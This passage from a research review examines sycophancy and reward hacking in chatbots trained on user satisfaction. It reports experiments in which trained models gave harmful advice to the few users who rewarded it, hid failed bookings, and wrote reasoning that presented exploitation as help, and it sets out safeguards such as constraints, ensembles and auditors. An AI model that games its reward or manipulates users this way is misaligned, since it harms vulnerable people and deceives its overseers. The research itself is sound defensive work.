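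GPT-4o-mini often missed such replies, even though the error was in its input and its instructions were to treat hiding one as deception. In the therapy and politics settings, it flagged most of the harmful conversations, but the model being trained learned the behaviour anyway. The online post explains this as extrapolation. Among the conversations that passed the filter, slightly worse advice still got higher ratings than good advice, and the model's advice kept getting worse until the filter was rejecting nearly all of its therapy conversations. Removing every clearly harmful example is therefore not enough if the ratings of the rest still favour worse replies.

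The researchers also mixed in examples from two public safety-training datasets. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour in therapy, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data, but it improved the model's results on standard safety tests. Lower scores in the table are better.

| Model | Swayed by the user's suggested answer | Swayed by the user's opinion of a text | Toxic language |
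|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, all gameable, with safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The model that harmed 2% of its users scored slightly better on all three tests than the original. The one trained with safety data looked much safer than the original, although it still encouraged harmful habits. These tests contain no profiles of gameable users, so they don't trigger harmful behaviour in a model that targets such users.

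Written reasoning was not a reliable warning either. When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it occasionally described exploiting the user's weakness but usually presented the harmful advice as good for the user. According to the profile in an extreme test, thousands of doctors were certain a drug would kill the user, but the model reasoned that the doctors were wrong.

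### What the simulation leaves open

These experiments show how training on gameable feedback affects a model, but they don't measure how often real people give such feedback. The researchers wrote the gameable users' tastes into the instructions for the model that rated the replies. They acknowledge that real booking tools don't always fail and that harmful actions don't always make users happier. In most of the mixed tests, the profile or the opening message also made the two groups fairly easy to tell apart.

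Williams and colleagues answer that their conclusion requires only a small minority of gameable users. Such a minority plausibly exists, because people like to have their views confirmed, often rate a reply before its consequences appear, and cannot see everything a chatbot does. In the booking setting, no user, however sensible, can see everything the chatbot does.

The researchers also point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do dangerous things occurred on some of the few platforms known to optimise for user feedback. This suggests a link, but it does not show that the training caused those cases. Controlled experiments with people provide better evidence, though about a milder form of influence.

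### What flattering advice does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 language models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. One test used 2,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which the forum had judged the poster to be at fault. The models endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of cases. They also endorsed the actions in 47% of statements about harmful acts such as lying or forging a signature.

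Cheng and colleagues report that models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This figure seems to be an average of percentage-point differences rather than a relative increase. On ordinary requests for advice, people endorsed the action in 39% of cases, and on this reading the models did so in about 87%. The models included GPT-4o and others of its generation, so newer ones may behave differently.

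The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being at fault in a conflict and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either supported or criticised them. The table gives the estimated effect of the supportive version compared with the critical one, on scales from 1 to 7.

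| | Imagined conflicts, tone varied | Imagined conflicts, stated author varied | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People preferred the flattering advice, which made them less willing to apologise. When they wrote a message to the other person, 50% apologised or admitted fault after flattering advice, compared with 75% after critical advice. A developer who trained a model on quality ratings or return visits would therefore reward flattery.

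Making the reply warmer or more machine-like did not change its effect on participants' judgements. Participants who were told that an AI had written the reply trusted it less than a human's, but it influenced them just as much. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people prefer flattery because they value seeing themselves as good and tend to trust a source that judges in their favour. Participants often called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "fair", so many apparently did not notice the flattery.

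The main limitation is that the other chatbot disapproved of the participants, so part of the difference may come from its criticism. The researchers considered a neutral version but found that people often read neutral replies as approval. In the experiment with real conflicts, nobody established who was at fault, so some participants who felt more in the right may have been correct. The imagined conflicts are clearer because the Reddit forum had judged the participants' side to be in the wrong.

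### A neutral comparison over three weeks

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, ran a trial with 1,364 people. For three weeks, participants discussed personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no chatbot. A second model removed any remaining approval from the neutral chatbot's replies. The researchers chose topics in which the user had done or was considering something possibly unwise, so the results do not describe ordinary use.

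In session after session, people who used the flattering chatbot felt better, felt more understood and found the conversations more helpful than users of the neutral chatbot did. Outside the conversations, they did not become more open to being wrong or feel more understood by other people. At the end of the trial, they were slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than the neutral chatbot's users (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although they spent as much time with others. This difference is small and comes from an exploratory measure, so it needs to be replicated. But the flattering chatbot would have scored higher throughout the trial if users had rated it at the end of each conversation.

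In another experiment, 500 people briefly tried all three chatbots without knowing which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

In a separate study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one conversation with the flattering chatbot did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral chatbot did. This qualifies the earlier experiments by Cheng and colleagues, but both results may be right because the two teams measured different things. Some of the effect Cheng and colleagues found may also have come from the critical chatbot making people doubt themselves.

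### How users rate conversations that may harm them

*Who's in Charge?* looked at real conversations with Claude for "disempowerment potential", the potential to leave users with false beliefs, or with judgements or actions that do not fit their own values. For example, the chatbot might confirm that a user's family is spying on them, declare a partner toxic, or write every message the user sends in a romance.

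Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025. At that rate, a hundred million conversations a day would still include 76,000 such cases. Milder cases were much more common in some areas, and about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind.

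The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with a moderate or severe risk had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The pattern was similar across subjects, so happier users in some subjects don't fully explain it.

Ratings were also above average when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, but well below average when users appeared to have acted or judged against their own values. Part of that difference comes from the method, because expressions of regret were one of the main signs used to identify such actions. For example, some users had sent a message that the chatbot wrote for them, then came back and complained that "it wasn't me". Most of those who had adopted a false belief expressed no regret, and a user who still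 believes the chatbot has no reason to press thumbs-down.

These results do not show that users preferred the risky replies to better ones, since nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply. The labels also came from a language model, and most describe a risk of harm rather than actual harm.

To test whether training could affect how often a model gives risky replies, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite them. They then selected among the replies using a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Stronger selection neither substantially increased nor reduced the share of risky replies. The reward model's other aims may have offset users' liking for such replies, but they did not shift selection towards safer ones.

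### When raising someone's mood is help

Making people feel better is often good. Someone who writes to a chatbot after a bad day may want nothing else, and friends, nurses and teachers often lift people's spirits deliberately. A reply isn't suspicious just because it works by changing the user's state, since a clear explanation also changes what the user believes. *Who's in Charge?* similarly treats deference to a chatbot as harmful only if the deference distorts people's beliefs or leads them away from their own values. For users in acute crisis, the paper puts immediate safety ahead of independence.

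One way to separate support from manipulation is to ask users what they think once they know how things turned out. A patient may resent a physiotherapist's nagging but be grateful for it a month later. The restaurant customer in the booking experiment is delighted until they arrive and find no table. But later approval doesn't prove that the user was treated well, because the chatbot may have changed the beliefs that the user judges by. The people who still believed in a conspiracy would presumably approve of the conversation that convinced them.

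Another test is whether the influence would still work if the user knew its aim. The physiotherapist can say "I'm encouraging you so that you keep exercising" and the encouragement still works. The chatbot that discouraged a user from attending a film festival could not have told the user that skipping the festival would save it from reporting an error. Telling people that they are talking to an AI is not enough to meet this test, because the participants who knew that an AI had written their advice did not necessarily know that it was designed to agree with them.

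Accuracy also matters. The RLVER user whose idea was rejected might have welcomed praise even knowing the chatbot's aim, but the chatbot had no evidence for the praise it gave. It could have said truthfully that speaking up in front of a dismissive boss is hard. But a chatbot can also manipulate a user with accurate statements. The chatbot that distracted the user from a failed booking did so by saying that subtitles can be tiring, which is true.

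A comforting reply can pass all three tests if the user asked for comfort and the chatbot tells them nothing false. The user's mood is then a reasonable measure of whether the reply worked. If the user asked for an honest opinion, a warm thank-you may mean only that the chatbot told them what they hoped to hear.

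## Ways to limit the damage

The right safeguard depends on whether the scorer makes errors, the score measures the wrong thing, or the chatbot raises the score by influencing people. Averaging several reward models, for example, can stop a chatbot from exploiting one model's mistakes, but it won't help if flattery really does please users.

### Optimising less

The simplest protection is to limit the satisfaction score's influence by giving it a small weight in the reward, using a strong KL penalty or stopping training early. In the business-plan example, mild optimisation mostly replaced blunt replies with kind ones, and flattery became dominant only later. But a small weight doesn't remove the cause of the problem, and even at the lower of Meta's two weights, the chatbot said "bye" nearly three times as often as the baseline.

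Stopping early also works only if training improves the model at first. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes training with an automatic checker that accepts some wrong answers. When the share of answers that exploited the checker started at 10%, acceptance and correctness both rose throughout the recorded period. When it started at 30%, correctness rose and later fell. At 50%, correctness fell from the beginning, so stopping at any point would not have produced a better model than the one before training.

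*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an invented example with the same problem. A model has five possible outputs, and the scorer gives its highest score to a worthless one that the model already produces half the time. The average true value starts at 0.31, and choosing the higher-scoring of two samples lowers it to 0.18. A chatbot that already flatters many of its users could get worse just as quickly.

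Early stopping also needs a second measure, because true quality can start to fall while the classifier's score is still rising. If the developer uses that second measure to choose among dozens of stopping points, it becomes a target too, and the developer needs a third measure to confirm the result.

### Using several scorers, or newer ones

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same reply. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists three ways to combine their scores: take the average, take the lowest, or lower the average when the models disagree. Suppose three models give a flattering reply 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and a kind, accurate one 0.65, 0.7 and 0.6. Averaging favours the flattering reply (0.70 against 0.65), while taking the lowest score favours the accurate one (0.6 against 0.3). Taking the lowest is safer here because one model correctly gave the flattering reply a low score, which averaging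 would dilute.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that cautious combinations of reward models eliminated overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling and improved results by up to 70%. Eliminating it in reinforcement learning also required a suitable KL penalty. As in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, quality was measured by a larger reward model's scores, so the results don't show that an ensemble can correct a bad target.

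How much averaging helps depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. If each model's error has standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ, the error of an average of n models has standard deviation

σ · √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If four reward models have independent errors, each with standard deviation σ, averaging their scores reduces the standard deviation of the error to 0.5σ. If the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.8, four models reduce it only to 0.92σ, and a hundred to 0.90σ. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that with unbiased reward models, the result approaches the best achievable one as the ensemble grows, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of models. The paper also notes that models fine-tuned from the same base model may share errors, which averaging cannot remove.

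Averaging the judgements of models from different developers may not stop a language model from exploiting the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward for answers to school mathematics problems was the average judgement of four models from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising. One of the four judges was the model in training, which may have made the reward easier to exploit.

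For a satisfaction score, reward models are likely to share errors. If a developer trains five of them on labels from one sentiment classifier, and that classifier wrongly labels text in a certain dialect as angry, all five will learn the mistake.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes a related safeguard for best-of-n sampling, which subtracts a penalty for uncertainty:

cautious score = score − λ × uncertainty

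Here λ sets the size of the penalty, which is meant to discourage replies unlike those on which the reward model is reliable. This should help against strings of garbled questions, which are rare in ordinary conversation. It should help less against flattery, because flattery is common there and a reward model can confidently predict that users will enjoy it.

Another option is to retrain the scorer on reactions to the chatbot's new replies. This would probably have reduced Meta's unwanted goodbyes. Few people will respond with a heart when a chatbot answers their greeting with "Bye!", so a reward model trained on their reactions can learn that the farewell was not what earlier users had liked. The formula from Gao and colleagues predicts a benefit from repeated retraining, but they did not test this prediction. Retraining also requires some users to receive the bad replies first. If users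 enjoy the fault, as with flattery, the new labels will favour it as the old ones did.

A developer can also search for exploits. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) uses a second program, the auditor, to detect exploits such as sycophancy and cut their reward. Among replies with very high scores, the original rewards for genuine replies and exploits differed by only 0.02. After the cuts, genuine replies kept 78% to 82% of their reward, while exploits kept only 5% to 7%. Harsher cuts reduced hacking further but also began to suppress genuine replies. The auditor is trained on examples of sycophancy, so somebody has to define sycophancy by a standard other than whether users are pleased.

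### Constraints instead of weighted sums

Developers usually combine helpfulness and satisfaction by adding them:

r = w₁ · r₁ + w₂ · r₂

Here r₁ is helpfulness, r₂ is predicted satisfaction, and w₁ and w₂ are their weights. In a weighted sum, high predicted satisfaction can make up for low helpfulness. A constraint prevents this by requiring a minimum level of helpfulness before satisfaction counts. The table compares two invented replies to a user who asks for an opinion on a business plan, using w₁ = 0.6 and w₂ = 0.4.

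| Reply | Helpfulness | Satisfaction | Weighted sum | Helpfulness of at least 0.7? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that the plan underestimates costs | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.64 | yes |
| Praises the plan and barely mentions costs | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.66 | no |

Praise gets the higher sum but fails the constraint. Raising the weight on helpfulness to 0.7 would put the other response ahead, 0.68 to 0.62. But slightly more helpful praise, with helpfulness of 0.6 and satisfaction of 0.9, would then win with 0.69. Changing the weights only changes how much satisfaction is needed to make up for poor help.

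One way to build the constraint into the reward is

reward = r₂ if r₁ ≥ 0.7

reward = r₁ − 1 if r₁ < 0.7

The honest reply gets 0.4 and the flattering one −0.5. Replies below the threshold still get more reward for being more helpful, so the model can learn to reach it. Above the threshold, extra helpfulness doesn't increase the reward, so a reply that scores 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.5 for satisfaction beats one that scores 0.95 and 0.4. Using the weighted sum above the threshold would reduce this problem.

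*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes constrained RLHF as setting minimum levels, chosen by the developer, for a model's performance as a whole. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) explains a common method that automatically adjusts the weight on each constrained measure, raising it while the model falls short of the minimum and lowering it once the model meets it.

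An average can hide bad replies, however. If the model can give only the two replies in the table and its average helpfulness must be at least 0.7, it can flatter one user in three:

⅔ × 0.8 + ⅓ × 0.5 = 0.7

The model could also flatter only the users who respond best to it, much as the therapy chatbot singled out the 2% of users who rewarded harmful advice. A limit on each reply would prevent this, provided the helpfulness score is accurate.

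Experiments with limits on individual replies have had mixed results. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) compares adding and multiplying two rewards, one from a program that checks the answer and one from a model that judges whether the answer looks like human work. In a coding task where cheating was easy, the program often accepted hacked solutions, but the model easily detected them. Adding the rewards still gave these solutions credit, while multiplying them reduced the total to zero. The choice between the two methods made a substantial difference to performance on this task, but little difference on a bug-fixing task.

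*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a similar problem with an agent that answers questions by searching. Its reward was the sum of a score for the outcome and several scores for good search behaviour, and the agent could earn the search scores even when its answer was wrong. Verma's remedy was to make the search scores depend on the answer being correct.

*When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026) tested a threshold in the reward for each step of a model's reasoning. Each step received seven scores, and its reward was normally their weighted average. If the score for logic or factual accuracy fell below 0.5, the reward was the lower of those two scores instead. Training with this rule had no measurable benefit. The paper attributes this to the rule still reducing the scores to one number before training uses them. A simpler reason may be that the final answer had a weight of 3 in the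 total reward, while the average over the steps had a weight of only 1. The researchers moved the threshold to the stage where the system chooses its final answer.

All of these methods depend on a good measure of helpfulness. If an automated helpfulness grader is also biased towards praise and gives the flattering reply 0.75, that reply passes the threshold and then wins because its satisfaction score is the highest.

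### Checking the score against results

Better scorers and constraints do not help if the score measures the wrong thing, so the developer has to compare the score with the actual outcome. For a shopping assistant, a program can check the order in the database. For a coding agent, a program can run tests and later measure how much of the code the user kept. The developer should also track how much work the agent attempts, which is how Cursor caught Composer avoiding risky edits.

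Bodhwani and colleagues show how to test a satisfaction score by deliberately making an agent worse. As they imposed stricter limits on one agent, its task success fell from 0.66 to 0.05, but its satisfaction scores hardly changed. Developers could run the same test before using a score as a reward, to learn whether it can detect a serious failure.

Cheap checks are useful in fewer cases. Bodhwani and colleagues tried a program that records only whether a conversation finished or broke off. On a set of working agents and deliberately impaired versions, its rankings matched task success slightly better than those of a paid model judge (rank correlations of 0.87 and 0.80). But in the main set of 25 agents, 96.5% of the 1,485 failed conversations ended normally, so this check would have missed them.

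They recommend running the quick check after every change. They recommend a full comparison with task outcomes when the judge, the simulated users or the range of candidates changes, or when the candidates are very close. A developer who trains on the score has reason to repeat the full comparison for each new model, because training can make the score a poor guide to true value, as it did in the business-plan example.

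Leaving close comparisons undecided can reduce errors. When Bodhwani and colleagues had their judge leave agents unranked if their scores differed by less than the noise, its error rate on the close pairs it still ranked fell from 31% to 14.8%.

Delayed ratings can catch faults that users discover later. The delay should fit the task. Someone with a restaurant booking can judge it after the meal, but someone who followed advice about drinking may need months. Missing answers can distort the result, because disappointed users may stop using the product. If 40 of 100 users are disappointed after a week, half of those 40 have left, and everyone else answers, the survey will show 25% disappointed instead of 40%. Contacting a random sample of users directly, including those who left, would reduce the bias but not remove it.

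### Keeping the score out of training

When a chatbot can raise its score by influencing users, the most direct safeguard is to leave the score out of its reward. Developers can still use the score to find conversations for people to review, as Nam and colleagues proposed, or to detect a bad release, as Anthropic apparently does by tracking swearing. Reviewers should also read a random sample of the happy conversations, because a search for unhappy messages will miss users who were pleased with a false answer.

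Using the score only to choose which model to release is still a form of optimisation, though a weaker one. Choosing one of ten versions passes at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information from the score into the released model, whereas training can use a separate score for each of millions of replies. But if a team chooses the best of ten versions each week and builds the next ten from it, the total can reach up to about 170 bits over a year.

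A system can be optimised against its judge without changing the model's weights. Wahi reports a case in which an automated search altered the prompt of a system that looks for defects. A model judge then accepted 80.0% of the system's explanations, up from 23.1%, because the new prompt imitated vocabulary that the judge tended to accept, but the system's precision in finding defects did not change.

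Wahi recommends keeping some evidence out of the whole process, and distinguishes new test cases from a new judge. New cases can show that a system has memorised the old ones, but if the same judge grades them, they won't show that the system has learned to produce whatever that judge scores highly. A developer using a satisfaction score could set aside requests where the correct answer is unwelcome and have experts grade the replies for accuracy.

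Asking users again later can reveal some kinds of influence, especially if the developer tells them what they could not see at the time, such as a failed booking. Users may still believe something false that they heard in the conversation, so somebody also has to check the chatbot's claims.

Average results can hide harm to a small group, so developers should report results for vulnerable users separately. Those results should include a measure of harm or of later outcomes, because reporting only satisfaction could make matters worse. In the therapy experiment, ratings rose most among the few users who received harmful advice, so a table of satisfaction by group would have made them appear to benefit most.

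It also needs enough data. A developer would have to sample about 20,000 conversations at random to find 400 with a group that makes up 2% of users. Identifying the group may require sensitive information, such as signs of a mental health crisis. The developer should keep that information away from the chatbot, which could otherwise use it to flatter users selectively.

### Learning from what users say was wrong

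A developer can train the model on what users say is wrong with a reply instead of scoring how users feel. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* does this by comparing the probability the model gives each word of its reply before and after it reads the complaint. Training Qwen3-8B on about 14,000 real conversations selected for containing feedback raised the share of prompts on which it followed every instruction from 83.9% to 85.0%. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, where a model judges answers to general requests, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. With randomly chosen conversations, the gains were smaller and a score for mathematics and coding fell slightly.

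One message can contain several kinds of feedback, and they shouldn't all change the model in the same way. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, have a copy of the model split each message into separate points and sort them into three groups:

- A fix is something every valid answer to the original request must satisfy, such as a factual correction.
- A refinement is compatible with the request but optional, such as explaining an idea through a cooking analogy.
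- Everything else leads to no change, including unclear remarks, new requests and reactions that don't ask for anything.

A plain "thank you" or "this is terrible" teaches the model nothing. With Qwen, about 19% of the points in real users' messages were fixes, 43% were refinements, and 38% were neither.

The method then trains two small add-ons to the model. The first learns to apply the fixes by default, using the same before-and-after comparison and a penalty for drifting from the original model. The second takes the request and the first add-on's draft, and either keeps the draft or suggests a refinement. For example, if a user asked for a pasta recipe and then said it should be vegan, the second add-on should suggest vegan ingredients for later recipes only if something in the new request calls for them.

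Li and colleagues trained two models on 15,000 examples of feedback from real users. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which each model followed every instruction, as checked by a program, and its win rate on AlpacaEval.

| Training | Qwen: instructions | Qwen: AlpacaEval | Ministral: instructions | Ministral: AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.6 | 44.5 | 65.9 | 63.8 |
| DPO on original and revised replies | 82.0 | 43.8 | 65.0 | 62.9 |
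| Learning from the whole message | 79.8 | 41.8 | 63.5 | 60.8 |
| Fixes and refinements both learned as defaults | 82.9 | 44.6 | 67.6 | 64.6 |
| Fixes and refinements learned separately | 86.4 | 47.7 | 69.7 | 66.4 |

Training Qwen on fixes and refinements together removed almost all of the improvement. This is good evidence that it matters how broadly the model generalises from its training. Scores on a test of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed.

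The third row conflicts with the gains reported for the earlier method. Li and colleagues used different conversations and trained only a small add-on, so the method may work better than it did in their test. The comparison with the untrained models is more reliable. The instruction test is too, because it doesn't depend on a model's subjective judgement.

Real feedback was also much less informative than simulated feedback. A model judged 97% of simulated users' first responses to be relevant, well supported, specific and actionable, compared with 50% of real users' responses. Results with simulated users may therefore make learning from complaints look easier than it is.

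This approach can still teach a model to agree with someone who is wrong. Suppose a chatbot advises against leaving cooked rice out overnight, and the user answers, "You're wrong, it's perfectly safe." The method doesn't separately check whether the user is right. If training on the complaint makes the model less likely to give the warning, other users will be less likely to get it too. The paper acknowledges that the method cannot distinguish harmless feedback from attempts to manipulate the model.

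Sorting the feedback provides some protection. The instructions tell the model that a user making a point is not evidence that the task required it, and a model with accurate information about rice should reject the complaint. But the model checks the point against its own knowledge, so it may accept a false correction on a subject where that knowledge is poor. The method would then treat the error as a requirement for every answer to that question. Li and colleagues did not test mistaken users, but they had another model review 500 points from real conversations that the system had labelled as fixes. It disagreed with the label for 66 of them (13%) and was uncertain about 12.

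An experiment by Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggests why this is hard to solve. They had a model choose between two revised replies, only one of which corrected a fault. It chose correctly in 87.7% of cases when it could have fixed the fault without help, but in only 72.2% when it had needed the user's feedback to fix it. A model is therefore less reliable at checking corrections in the cases where they are most useful. Training it on all user feedback will teach it some of the users' mistakes, but having it filter the feedback first will discard some valid corrections.

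Outside evidence can settle some of these disputes. A program can run the corrected code, and a food-safety agency's advice can answer the question about rice. When there is no such evidence, the developer can pass the complaint to a person who knows the subject and leave it out of training until that person has checked it.
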